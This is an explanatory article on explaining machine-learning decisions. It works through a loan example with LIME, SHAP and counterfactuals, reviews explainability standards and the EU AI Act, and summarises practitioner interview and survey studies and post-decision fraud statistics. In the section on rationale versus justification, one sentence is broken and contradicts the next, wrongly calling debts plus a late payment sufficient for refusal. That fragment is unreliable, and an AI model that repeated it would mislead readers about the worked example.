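# Explaining machine-learning systems without a standard method: what industry teams do

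## Explaining a model and what a standard would require

A machine-learning system is explainable if people can understand why it produced a given output. A machine-learning model is a mathematical rule that a computer fits to past examples, rather than one a programmer writes by hand. For instance, a lender supplies records of old loans, including which borrowers repaid, and the computer adjusts the rule until its scores match those outcomes as closely as possible. Companies use such models to screen loan applications, price insurance, sort job applicants and predict when a truck part will fail. Many of these models are too complex for anyone to understand by reading them, but customers, courts and the companies' own staff still ask for reasons for their outputs.

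Practitioners report that no method for explaining a model's decisions is generally accepted, so teams devise their own approaches. Some build custom dashboards, and some adapt tools from academic research. Others leave the model unexplained and collect statistics on how its decisions turned out.

### Opaque and interpretable models

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its logic directly. Examples include a short scorecard that adds and subtracts points and a small decision tree, which sorts cases by a few yes-or-no questions. Nobody can follow an opaque model from input to output in this way. A neural network with millions of parameters is opaque, and so is a model that adds up the results of several hundred decision trees.

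People use "black box" for both opaque models and secret ones, but the two need different remedies. In September 2025 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical specification on explainability, ISO/IEC TS 6254, that has a separate term for each. ISO/IEC (2025) define an opaque box as a system without intrinsic interpretability, meaning that its structure does not hold its criteria in an intelligible form. A closed box is a system from which a program can obtain only the outputs. A ten-line scorecard that a vendor keeps secret is closed but interpretable, so disclosure would solve the problem. A large neural network remains opaque even when anyone can download it.

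Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single output, such as one refused loan. A global explanation describes how the model generally arrives at its outputs, for instance by listing the inputs that most affect its scores across all applicants. A bank's risk manager may want a global explanation, but it can mislead an individual applicant, because income may matter most across 100,000 applications and still have played no part in that person's refusal.

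An interpretable model can serve as its own explanation. For an opaque model, engineers usually use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after they have built the model. A post-hoc explanation can be wrong about the model. Its faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computes.

### One refused loan, explained by several methods

Suppose a lender's model starts every applicant at 80 points, and the lender grants a loan at 62 points or more. The model deducts:

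- 6 points for a yearly income below €35,000;
- 8 points for debts above €10,000;
- 10 points for a late payment in the past year;
- 6 further points where low income and high debts occur together.

An applicant who earns €33,000, owes €12,000 and has paid one bill late loses all 30 points. She scores 50 and gets no loan. Anyone can read this rule and use it to check the methods below by hand. An analyst facing an opaque model would not have the rule and could only submit invented applications and look at the resulting scores. The methods below need only those applications and scores.

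LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates the model near one case. The program generates many variants of the application by changing some of the inputs, and obtains the model's score for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum of the inputs to those scores, giving the most weight to the variants closest to the real applicant. The coefficients of the sum are the explanation. If almost all the weight goes to variants that differ from the applicant in only one input, the explanation attributes 14 points to her debts, 12 to her income and 10 to the late payment. If every combination of changes has equal weight, the figures are 11, 9 and 10. The late payment moves from third place to second, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed. The software has a default width for the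 neighbourhood, but the theory gives no reason to prefer that width.

Shapley values come from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members: let the members join one at a time, note how much the total changes as each one joins, and average over every possible order of joining. In an explanation the inputs are the members and the score is the total. An input joins when it takes the applicant's value. Until then it holds the value of a reference case, the baseline, which here is an applicant with sufficient income, low debts and no late payments, who scores 80. Let n be the number of inputs, and let v(S) be the score when only the inputs in the set S have the applicant's values. The share of input i is then

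φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and n! is the number of possible orders of n things. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second is the change in score when i joins them. Low income costs 6 points if it joins before the debts and 12 if it joins after them, because the joint penalty then applies. Each happens in half of the six possible orders, so the share of income is 9 points. Debts cost 8 or 14, which averages to 11, and the late payment always costs 10. (The figures agree with the equal-weight LIME fit because no penalty in the example involves all three inputs at once.) The shares add up to 30, exactly the distance from 80 to 50. Shapley proved that his is the only division that satisfies a short list of conditions,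 among them that the shares add up to the total and that members who contribute equally receive equal shares.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), published by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee in 2017, made Shapley values practical for machine learning. The obstacle had been the amount of computation, since the number of combinations rises from eight with three inputs to more than a billion with thirty. Lundberg and Lee showed that a fit like LIME's, with one particular set of weights, returns the Shapley values, so a program can estimate them from a sample of combinations. SHAP also commonly replaces the single reference applicant with a sample of real ones. An input that has not yet been added takes the values of the people in the sample, and the program averages the resulting scores. The refused applicant's chart would start at the sample's average score and show how far each input moved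 her score from there, and a different sample would give different figures. Another weakness is that mixing one person's debts with another's income can create applicants who could hardly exist, and the model's scores for them enter the result.

LIME and SHAP are both feature attribution methods, which give every input a number for its share in one output. A counterfactual explanation instead describes a similar application that would have succeeded. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this approach in 2017 as a way to inform people about automated decisions without explaining the model's internal workings. A program searches for the smallest change to the inputs that raises the score enough for approval. The applicant would get the loan if she paid off €2,000 of debt, which would bring her score to 64, or if she earned €2,000 more, which would bring it to 62. A year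 without late payments would bring it only to 60, and she would still be refused, even though her Shapley values rank the late payment above income.

Both accounts are correct. The Shapley values divide the shortfall among the inputs, while the counterfactual finds the smallest change that would remove it. A lender that has to name two main reasons would name debts either way, but the second reason would be either the late payment or income, depending on which tool its engineers had installed. The counterfactual method also requires someone to define "smallest change" by deciding how a euro of debt compares with a euro of salary, or with a late payment that the applicant cannot undo.

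### What would make a method standard

A shop's scale shows what a standard practice involves. Everyone agrees that its purpose is to weigh goods for sale. An inspector who does not work for the shop tests it by a set procedure, placing known weights on it. The law fixes how large an error the scale may show, and a scale that exceeds that limit fails.

Explanations of models would need the same elements:

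- **An agreed purpose.** An explanation that helps an engineer find a fault may be useless to an applicant who wants to dispute a refusal.
- **A procedure.** It would have to settle the method and also the choices inside it, such as the width of LIME's neighbourhood or the baseline for SHAP, closely enough that two competent analysts reach the same answer.
- **A test that an explanation can fail.** The narrow LIME fit above implies that an applicant with none of the three problems would score 86 (the applicant's 50 plus 14, 12 and 10). The model gives such a person 80. A standard would fix which cases to check and how large an error is too large.
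- **An independent person to apply the test**, since the team that built an explanation has reasons to pass it.

The most obvious candidate for a standard, ISO/IEC TS 6254, does not prescribe a method. ISO/IEC call it a "non-exhaustive taxonomy and list of approaches", and its scope covers methods that "can be used" to meet stakeholders' objectives. It includes error analysis, local and global post-hoc methods, inherently interpretable models, and systems that generate a rationale alongside their output. A team can use it to compare its options at each stage from a system's conception to its retirement. But because the list is non-exhaustive, a method's absence from it is not grounds for rejecting that method. The document is also a technical specification, a form ISO uses for subjects on which a full international standard cannot yet be agreed.

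ISO/IEC deliberately allow for a variety of explanations. They discuss the objectives of ten kinds of stakeholder, including developers, auditors, regulators and the "AI subject", roughly the person affected by a system's decision. A developer needs an explanation that refers to the system's inner workings, while a loan applicant is better served by factors she can understand and control. ISO/IEC write that an explanation for her can favour comprehension over faithfulness to those workings. Their definitions therefore accept either a rationale or a justification as the content of an explanation. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision process, whereas a justification identifies causes sufficient to arrive at the decision, without assuming which causes actually affected it.

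The difference is easy to see in the loan example. "You had high debts and a late payment" is a sufficient ground for refusal, because those two problems alone bring the score to 62 minus nothing to spare

A clerk who reasoned this way would be wrong, since 62 points is enough for the loan. "You had a low income and high debts" justifies the decision, because those problems alone bring the score down to 60. But it is an incomplete account of what the model computed, because it leaves out the late payment, which lowered the score by another 10 points.

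ISO/IEC offer a clause on evaluating the explainability component and a useful term for testing, behavioural accuracy, which means how well the outcomes people expect from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. The definition sets no pass mark. The German standards institute took a similar approach two years earlier. DIN (2023) presents DIN SPEC 92001-3 as a guide to explainability for any field of use and states that it is not a requirements specification.

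IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, comes closer to a test. It sets graded levels of transparency for autonomous systems, with separate levels for groups such as users and accident investigators, so an assessor can find that a system has missed a level. The levels cover what a system makes available to each group, but not whether LIME, SHAP or another method should produce it. In the paper *In Terms of Explainability*, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) cite the IEEE standard as recognising a need for explainability standards, but still find no universally applicable definition or guide for building explainable systems. They compare four published definitions of an explanation, all of which depend on whether the recipient comes to understand something. None of the four mentions correctness, which they propose to add.

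The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to risk, could give standards more force. Under the Act, a provider who follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested, reviewed and listed in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption means that public authorities must prove that the system does not comply. The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including logging, human oversight, and transparency and information for users, but explainability is not a separate area.

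The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed an April 2025 deadline for the standards and then an extended deadline of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems partly because the standards were missing. Parliament and the Council approved the amending act that delayed them in June 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026). The rules will apply from December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

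One harmonised standard, EN 18286, was in place by October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect to 14 October. The standard covers quality management, meaning how AI providers organise and maintain their controls. The standards more closely related to explanation were still in development. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* has a draft part on transparency, with requirements and guidance for providers in any sector. CEN-CENELEC sent the part on logging to its members for enquiry in May 2026. Public comment on the German edition of the human-oversight part, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), ran until 7 October.

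Even a finished transparency standard might not give a refused loan applicant an explanation. ISO/IEC define transparency as communicating appropriate information about a system, such as its performance and limitations, and treat explainability separately. Under that definition, a provider could be transparent by giving the lender a good manual, without giving reasons for any single refusal. Leue and colleagues cite an analysis of the AI Act by Walke and others, who concluded that its provisions are too abstract to yield specific metrics for explainability. Companies that want a procedure and a pass mark for explainability currently have to write their own.

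### Three questions about a decision

Accountability for a decision that a model makes or shapes means establishing whether the decision was right, what drove it, and who must answer for it and correct it.

Whether a decision was right depends on the facts behind it, the lender's policy and the law. A model's overall accuracy is of little help in judging a single decision. If 5 percent of a model's refusals are mistaken, that doesn't show whether a particular applicant was wrongly refused. In lending there is even less evidence, because nobody finds out whether a person who never received the loan would have repaid it.

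Attributions and counterfactuals, to the extent that they are faithful, explain what drove a decision, but not whether it was right. Suppose that €3,000 of the applicant's recorded debt belongs to a loan she has already repaid. SHAP would still attribute 11 points to her debts, and it would be correct about the model. But with her true debts of €9,000, she would have scored 64 and should have received the loan.

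The explanation may help her notice the mistake, but correcting it requires someone with the duty to hear her objection, the means to check the record and the power to reverse the refusal. A vendor may have built the model, a credit bureau supplied the data and a consultant added the SHAP charts, and each can refer her to another. There is an accountability gap when nobody can give the reasons for a decision, check those reasons or be made to correct the decision.

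## What practitioners say they do

Researchers have learned about explanation work inside companies mainly by interviewing the people who do it. Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine German, one Swiss and one Nigerian, for *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* They asked how each person defines explainability, which practices they use, what makes the work difficult and which other system qualities suffer from explainability. Nine interviewees worked for firms that supply AI systems to other businesses, four worked in the automotive industry and one worked for a policymaking agency. Eight were data scientists, and the rest included system architects, a safety expert and an employee responsible for AI ethics.

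For eight of the fourteen, Habiba and colleagues recorded "no standard practices". The other six had a practice to name:

- A data scientist at the policymaking agency demonstrated how a model's inputs relate to one another and presented the results in everyday language.
- An architect of face-recognition systems used existing open-source tools.
- A data scientist at a supplier of e-commerce systems built custom implementations, meaning explanation tools made for one system or client. They included dashboards for different audiences.
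- A data scientist at another AI supplier used Shapley values.
- A data engineer who worked on insurance systems used LIME and Shapley values.
- A data scientist who worked with audio data used a hybrid design, which pairs an opaque model with statistics collected after its decisions.

The e-commerce data scientist said the biggest challenge was the lack of ready-made tools. The data scientist at the policymaking agency relied partly on principal component analysis, a technique that condenses many overlapping inputs into a few combined ones. Principal component analysis describes the data, but it can't show why a model gave one person a particular score.

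### What "no standard practices" means

Six of the eight interviewees described at least some way of explaining their models when asked what creates a need for explanation and how they meet it.

| Interviewee | Audience | What the person described |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientist, automotive | Technical staff | Figures, statistics and SHAP |
| Data scientist, demand forecasting | Technical staff | Performance metrics, SHAP or other measures of feature importance |
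| Data scientist, real estate | End users | Meetings and various tools |
| AI ethics employee, automotive | End users | Talks with clients about their expectations, then a tool to suit them |
| AI safety expert, automotive | End users | Pilot tests and visualisations |
| Data scientist, automotive | End users | Reproducible results and unbiased datasets |
| Architect, autonomous driving | Technical staff | Nothing specific |
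| Data manager, AI supplier | Both | Nothing specific |

Two of the eight use SHAP, but for two of the other six, using SHAP counts as a named practice. The label therefore doesn't separate people who use a recognised tool from people who don't. It seems to depend on how each person talked about the work, and another reader of the same transcripts might have counted six or ten.

The interviewees have no rule for deciding which tool to use, for whom and with what settings. The data scientist with the hybrid design said there were no universally defined best practices and that the choice often depended on what was feasible and usable in the case at hand. None of the practices Habiba and colleagues list includes a pass mark or an examiner from outside the team.

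Practitioners most often lack a standard method when explaining models to people without technical training. All three interviewees who said they used open-source tools, LIME or Shapley values were explaining models to engineers and other technical staff. Of the seven who named end users as an audience, five had no standard practice. Habiba and colleagues conclude that data scientists may turn to LIME and Shapley values for legal and technical audiences but have no comparable method for end users. The study also uses "end user" broadly. The e-commerce data scientist's end users included business teams and regulators, and the study has no separate category for people affected by a model, such as a refused loan applicant.

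### Obstacles and trade-offs

The most common challenge, named by ten of the fourteen interviewees, was communicating with non-technical people. Seven named the lack of standardised approaches, and six named the difficulty of understanding an opaque model. Five mentioned balancing explainability with other qualities, and five mentioned user trust. Limited resources, changing data and safety rules came up two or three times each.

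Three interviewees who used SHAP or LIME to meet legal requirements said that people unfamiliar with the tools may still struggle to understand the results. This was the most common complaint, and a standard way of computing explanations would not remove it. The automotive safety expert preferred to give users measures they can grasp, such as false-alarm rates, because the inner workings of an algorithm could overwhelm them. However, these measures describe the model as a whole and don't tell an applicant why she was refused.

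When the interviewers asked about the trade-offs of explainability, nine people named security and privacy. A detailed explanation of a fraud alert, for example, could help fraudsters avoid triggering another. Seven named accuracy, and six named performance and resources. Two mentioned data quality, and two said the right balance depends on the application.

How much accuracy a team loses depends on how it explains its model. SHAP and other post-hoc methods don't change the model, so they can't make it less accurate, although they do take computing time. Replacing an opaque model with a simpler one can reduce accuracy. The real-estate data scientist described this choice: "we have to scale down to make it explainable." The interviews record people's experience of the loss but don't measure it. A team would have to build both models and compare them on its own data to find out how much less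 accurate the simpler one is.

Habiba and colleagues conclude that industry lacks a standardised framework for explainability. Fourteen interviews can't show how common any practice is, especially since eight interviewees came from the researchers' own networks and six through referrals. But the interviews are evidence against the existence of a generally accepted standard. If nine in ten practitioners had one, fewer than one in 50,000 random samples of fourteen people would include eight or more without it. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the sample wasn't random and five interviewees shared an employer with at least one other.

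The interviewers may also have influenced the answers by starting each session with slides about requirements engineering, which means working out and writing down what a system must do. The slides may have made participants more likely to describe their difficulties as missing requirements. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026) later examined that subject with practitioners at Daimler Truck.

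### Earlier interviews: builders, breakers and consumers

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 people at 20 companies in fields such as banking, health care, transport and social media. They divided the people who work on or with a model into builders, breakers and consumers. Builders design and test the model and connect it to the company's data. Breakers use other kinds of expertise to find its faults. For example, a physician may notice a medically implausible pattern, a product manager checks whether the model serves its business goal, and an auditor checks whether it meets legal requirements. Consumers use the model's output to make decisions, and many of them work for the same company as the builders. One person can have more than one role.

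In the loan example, the data scientist is a builder, the risk officer is a breaker, the loan officer is a consumer, and the applicant has no role. One bank's head of AI told Hong and colleagues that bank representatives need a justification to give customers who are refused a loan. The representatives also have an interest in granting more loans, so they look for explanations that suggest how to turn a refusal into an approval. Customers then depend on these representatives to pass the explanation on.

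Many of the builders had tried LIME and SHAP, and they were generally uneasy about such methods because of their instability and limited transparency. A principal data scientist in banking called LIME "highly volatile". His results varied widely with the inputs he used and with the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. LIME picks its variants of an application at random, so its figures can change even when the applicant, the model and the settings stay the same. Generating more variants reduces this variation but takes longer.

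The same data scientist got consistent results from SHAP, but would not say that this made it good enough. Consistency is easier to check than faithfulness because it only requires running the program again. But a method can return the same misleading answer every time, and SHAP's figures depend on the chosen baseline.

Hong and colleagues found that builders also had no established method or common set of tools for comparing models. Many builders described comparison as one of their most important tasks, since a team usually tries several versions before it settles on one.

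Explanations also helped builders win over their colleagues. The banking data scientist said that he had gradually gained the trust of auditors and compliance staff by giving them plots and other information that they could pass on to their superiors. In return, his team gained more freedom to choose its models. A few interviewees implied that simply having an explanation could reassure people, who took it as a sign that the team had done its work properly. An explanation that changes from one run to the next can have the same effect if nobody reruns it.

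Seventeen of the 22 interviewees were data scientists or machine-learning engineers. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not interview people in every role they describe, so builders provided most of the account of what breakers and consumers need.

### Who received the explanations

In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) studied how companies used explanations. They interviewed about fifty people from about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations had used them.

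Most of the explanations served engineers who wanted to check or repair a model. Of the eight selected uses that Bhatt and colleagues list, five provided explanations to machine-learning engineers, and the other three provided them to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None was for the borrower, the policyholder or the person whose post a moderator might remove.

One of the organisations supplied explanations of credit-risk models to financial institutions. Before an institution deployed a model, its risk analysts reviewed the Shapley values to see whether the model relied on the inputs a human would use for the same task. Decision-makers could also see the values, and customer-support staff could use them to tell people what had gone into a decision, but the institutions did not show the values directly to applicants. The supplier had also tried LIME and found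 that its explanations did not match human intuition.

Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations generally treated experts' judgement as the truth against which to measure an explanation. This is risky because when an explanation surprises an expert, the method may have failed, or it may have accurately described a model that works in a strange way. A risk analyst who discards surprising explanations will miss the problem in the second case.

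Organisations had practical reasons for not showing explanations to customers. One organisation in the insurance industry wanted to tell drivers which past customers had most influenced the assessment of their risk. It hoped to find drivers similar to the customer, but the calculation often picked out unusual drivers who influenced everybody's result. The calculation also took too long. Privacy was another concern, since some explanations could help an outsider reconstruct the model's training data.

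The organisations in the sample were probably more interested in explanation than most. Fiddler Labs, which sells software for monitoring and explaining models, led the interviews with people who did not yet use such tools. Most of the other organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the field. The sample is therefore more likely to overstate the use of explanations for customers than to understate it.

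### Company routines without a common standard

More recent research suggests that companies have become better organised. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners that appeared between 2019 and August 2025. In studies from before 2022, including Hong and colleagues', team members often improvised explanations without clear guidance. Since 2023, according to the review, designing explainable systems has increasingly become "a deliberate and repeatable organizational practice". Its evidence includes companies that set explicit goals for explainability and others that internally audit their models' transparency.

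Deng and colleagues also cite Habiba and colleagues' interviews with German practitioners as evidence of this change. They write that the practitioners described formalised requirements and practices for explainability, shaped by law, clients, risk management and ethical policies.

The interviews support only part of this description. The practitioners did attribute the demand for explanations to those sources, but Habiba and colleagues recorded no standard practice for most of them and wrote that a comprehensive process for capturing explainability requirements was lacking. Deng and colleagues cite the same interviews to show that practitioners increasingly customise SHAP and LIME for their audiences. Some interviewees did adapt their explanations this way, but the researchers interviewed each person only once, so they could not have observed an increase. Elsewhere, Deng and colleagues list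 the interviews among studies in which practitioners struggled to turn company policies into daily engineering work.

The review cites six other studies as evidence of the same change, so its conclusion does not depend on this one. That conclusion is also consistent with industry having no standardised framework, because companies can have their own routines without sharing a standard across the profession.

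Suppose one lender produces a SHAP chart for every refused application, always using the same software and baseline, and a manager signs the results. Another lender does the same with counterfactuals. Both practices are repeatable, but they could give the applicant in the earlier example different reasons, and the lenders have no common rule for choosing a method.

A routine still improves accountability within a company, because it leaves records and an auditor can check whether employees followed the procedure. This check doesn't show whether the procedure produces faithful explanations. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts documents and reviews that satisfy a regulator but do not change its practices or reduce its risks.

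Training has not kept up with the new procedures. More than 120 of the 161 studies in the review found that practitioners often lacked the expertise for this work, even when it was part of their job. More than 100 found that the available guidelines and tools were too abstract to apply to real systems. These figures cover responsible AI as a whole, including fairness and privacy. One of the studies, by Kaur and colleagues (2020), looked at explanation tools in particular and found that data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour.

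Responsibility can also become unclear when several companies contribute to one system. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), whom Deng and colleagues cite, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see how its suppliers made their decisions. A lender may have a procedure for producing SHAP charts and still be unable to find out why its vendor included a particular input in the model.

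The evidence for a change over time also has weaknesses. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and each study recruited different people. Researchers who interview specialists in responsible AI in 2024 will hear about more procedures than researchers who interviewed ordinary developers in 2019, even if nothing has changed. Vaast (2025) avoided this problem by returning in 2023 to 26 practitioners who had given interviews in 2020. The practitioners perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, but that is a change in awareness and does not show how they explain their models.

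### How people choose and check a method

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) report a survey of 34 people who had used post-hoc explanation methods. Twenty-four worked in academia and only six in industry, so the results reflect researchers more than company teams. Respondents could give several answers to most questions.

Twenty-four respondents had used feature attribution, and together they named 16 techniques, at least eight of which had only one user in the survey. People often chose a technique for reasons that had little to do with the problem they were working on. Ease of implementation or good documentation was a reason for 52.9 percent, and popularity for 47.1 percent, while only 29.4 percent cited rigorous research. Some of the variety may still be reasonable, because the problems differed.

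*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes Shapley values as the "de facto" standard for feature attribution, meaning that they are dominant in practice. Their widespread use does not settle which baseline to choose or how large an error to accept. The same study examined 3,735 instances of people working with AI and found that the usual numerical measures of an explanation's quality poorly predicted how clear people found it or how confident they felt in their decisions. A team therefore could not assume that its users would better understand the explanation with the best score. A simple explanation can also be very clear to users and still misrepresent how the model works.

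Many respondents to the survey had no reliable way to check their explanations:

- 44.1 percent compared them with expert knowledge.
- 35.3 percent used a quantitative measure.
- 11.8 percent carried out a user study.
- 23.5 percent did not evaluate whether the explanations were correct, and some of these assumed that they were because they matched expectations.

When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked about difficulties, 44.1 percent said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The same share had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users.

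Even so, 26 of the 34 respondents (76.5 percent) said that the explanations had helped them at least moderately. Fifteen did not know how to check the explanations, so at least seven people must be in both groups.

Those seven or more people may well have been right about the benefit, because an engineer can treat an explanation as a hint and test it. If a SHAP chart suggests that a model relies on an applicant's customer number, she can remove that input and see what happens. The chart is useful if it leads her to a real fault, even if its figures are inaccurate. A refused applicant can't run this test, so if the explanation gives the wrong reason, she may spend a year fixing something that made no difference.

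Engineers and other specialists were still the most common audience, as they had been in the study by Bhatt and colleagues. In the newer survey, 61.8 percent of respondents had produced explanations for machine-learning researchers and practitioners, 50 percent for experts in other fields and 29.4 percent for non-experts. Only three respondents, or 8.8 percent, named compliance with regulations as a goal, whereas legal requirements were a prominent reason for explaining a model among the people Habiba and colleagues interviewed. The difference probably reflects the large share of academics in the survey.

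The percentages are less precise than they look, because each of the 34 respondents accounts for almost three percentage points. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, the true share who don't know how to check an explanation could be anywhere from about 29 to 61 percent. Moshkovitz and colleagues also note that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, which would inflate the 76.5 percent figure.

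Nine further respondents had used only interpretable models, and Moshkovitz and colleagues left them out of the main results. Seven said their approach had helped significantly, and two said it had helped moderately. They did not have to check whether a separate explanation matched the model, because they could read the model itself. But nine people are too few for a comparison, and they may have been working on problems for which a simple model was good enough.

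### Many methods, few agreed tests

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that practitioners lack guidance because researchers have put new methods ahead of clear goals and tests. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. Of these papers, 77 percent proposed a new method, 11 percent formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and 11 percent included a study with human users.

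The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88 percent of them. An error rate of 12 percent makes little difference to the finding that most papers propose new methods. But the two figures of 11 percent are only rough estimates, because the error rate is as large as they are. The count also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

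Of the papers, 56 percent claimed to test faithfulness, but their tests measure different things. Some researchers replace the values that a model has learned with random ones. If the explanation stays the same, it can't have depended on what the model learned. Others change the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. A third group removes those inputs from the data, retrains the model and measures how much its performance falls. An explanation method can pass one of these tests and fail another, and researchers have not agreed on which result should decide whether it is faithful.

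Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers who propose new methods to define what an explanation is for, make claims that an experiment could refute, and test the explanation with its intended users. They also answer three objections to putting such foundations first.

The paper argues that even if today's methods are too flawed to build on, as some researchers might say, foundations can still consist of goals and tests that future methods will have to meet. They do not have to be theorems about existing methods.

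Others might prefer quick experiments because practitioners need help now and theoretical work can take years. The counterargument is that understanding basic principles better could bring larger advances and prevent wasted effort. This is a prediction, and the survey gives some support to the case for quick experiments, since most respondents already found the available methods useful.

The remaining objection is that agreement on explanation methods might emerge the way working designs did in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses large neural networks. Engineers found those designs long before anyone could explain why they worked. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, because everyone could see which model made better predictions, while explanation methods have no such measure. This is the strongest answer, and it applies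 to companies as well as researchers. A lender can compare two credit models by checking how well each predicted which borrowers would repay. If two explanation methods produce different reasons for the same refused application, the lender has no agreed way to decide which reasons to give the applicant.

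## An opaque model with statistics added after the decision

Only one of the fourteen practitioners in the interview study, a data scientist who worked with audio data, said he used a hybrid design that combines an opaque model with statistics added after the decision. His explanations were for engineers and other technical staff, and he also used context information to help people understand decisions.

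Habiba and colleagues do not specify which statistics the interviewee used, describe the system, or report whether the statistics helped anybody. The interview is good evidence that one team works this way, but it does not show how well the approach works. A team that wanted to copy the design would have to decide for itself what to count, and an invented insurance example can illustrate those choices. Two real systems, a British benefit-fraud model and the Apple Card, show what outsiders could and could not learn from such statistics.

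### How the design can work

The team's program logs every decision, along with the inputs, model version, score and resulting action. Staff later record how each case turned out. The team computes statistics from these records, and the program displays the relevant ones beside each new decision. For example, an investigator who opens a flagged insurance claim might read that 35 of 50 earlier claims with a similar score were fraudulent, but she would not learn why the model flagged this one.

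Several kinds of statistics are possible:

- error rates, which count how often the model flagged honest claims or missed fraudulent ones;
- calibration, which compares the scores with what happened;
- results in similar cases, such as the 35 out of 50 above;
- reversal rates, meaning how often an appeal overturned the decision.

The philosopher Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, gives the definition of calibration as P(Y = 1 | s = r) = r, where s is the score and Y is 1 if the outcome occurs. For example, 70 percent of the claims that a calibrated model scores at 0.7 should turn out to be fraudulent, and every other score should match its fraud rate in the same way.

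Learning the outcome is usually the hardest step, because the decision itself can prevent anyone from finding out. A lender, for example, can't observe whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) notes that in fraud detection, practitioners never verify the cases that a system classifies as fraud, while the accepted ones eventually prove good or bad. An insurer that investigates flagged claims and pays the rest has the opposite problem, because it learns whether the flagged claims were fraudulent but not whether the others were.

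### An invented example with 10,000 claims

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 car-insurance claims in a year. An opaque model flags 400 of them, and investigators examine all 400 and confirm fraud in 240. The model's precision, meaning the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, is 240/400, or 60 percent. The other 160 claimants are honest and wait for their money while the insurer investigates.

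Precision would be 60 percent whether the 9,600 unflagged claims included no frauds or 2,000. To estimate how many frauds the model misses, the insurer has to investigate some of the unflagged claims. It picks 200 at random and finds 4 frauds, a rate of 2 percent. If the rate is the same among all 9,600, the model missed about 192 frauds. Its recall, the share of all frauds that it flags, is then 240/(240 + 192), or about 56 percent.

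| Statistic | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 240 of 400 flagged claims | 60% |
| Recall | 240 of about 432 frauds | 56% |
| Honest claims flagged | 160 of about 9,568 honest claims | 1.7% |
| Accuracy | about 9,648 of 10,000 claims | 96.5% |

Accuracy, the share of all claims that the model classifies correctly, is the least useful of these figures. A model that never flagged a claim would be 95.7 percent accurate, because that share of claims is honest. The choice between precision and the rate for honest claims also matters, because an insurer could truthfully advertise that its model flags fewer than 2 in 100 honest customers even though 4 in 10 of the people it investigates are honest.

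The estimate of recall is much less certain than the estimate of precision because it depends on only four frauds, found in a sample of 200 unflagged claims. The true fraud rate among unflagged claims could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 5 percent. The model may therefore have missed between 75 and 483 frauds, so its recall could be anywhere from 33 to 76 percent. An audit of 2,000 claims that found the same rate would narrow the range for recall to between 48 and 63 percent, but it would require investigating five times as many claims as the model flagged, nearly all of them filed by honest people.

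Four cases also can't show what kinds of fraud the model misses, which can matter as much as how many it misses. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) found this with a language model that labelled job advertisements as remote or not. The advertisements it labelled "remote" almost always were, so a researcher who checked only those would have approved the labels. The problem was the remote jobs it had missed. An insurance model with respectable recall might likewise catch nearly every exaggerated repair bill and almost no staged accidents.

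Reversal rates have a similar gap. Suppose that, of the 240 people whose claims the insurer refused as fraudulent, 30 appeal and 12 win. Those 12 reversals are 40 percent of appeals but only 5 percent of refusals, and nobody has reviewed the other 210 refusals. Some of the people who didn't appeal were guilty, and others may have lacked the time or the documents. The 12 successful appeals would also lower the model's precision from 60 to 57 percent, since investigators had counted those claims as fraud.

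### A random audit in the British benefits system

The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) describes a working system with this kind of audit. Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, and new claimants can request part of their first payment early. The department (DWP) paid 1.4 million of these advances in the year to March 2025. A machine-learning model scores the requests and sends those with a high risk of fraud to an employee, who approves or declines them.

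The DWP also sends employees a random sample of requests that the model scores as low-risk, which lets it estimate how much fraud the model misses. It doesn't tell employees a request's score or whether the model referred it, so they can't treat a referral as evidence of guilt. An insurer could copy both measures at little expense beyond the extra investigations.

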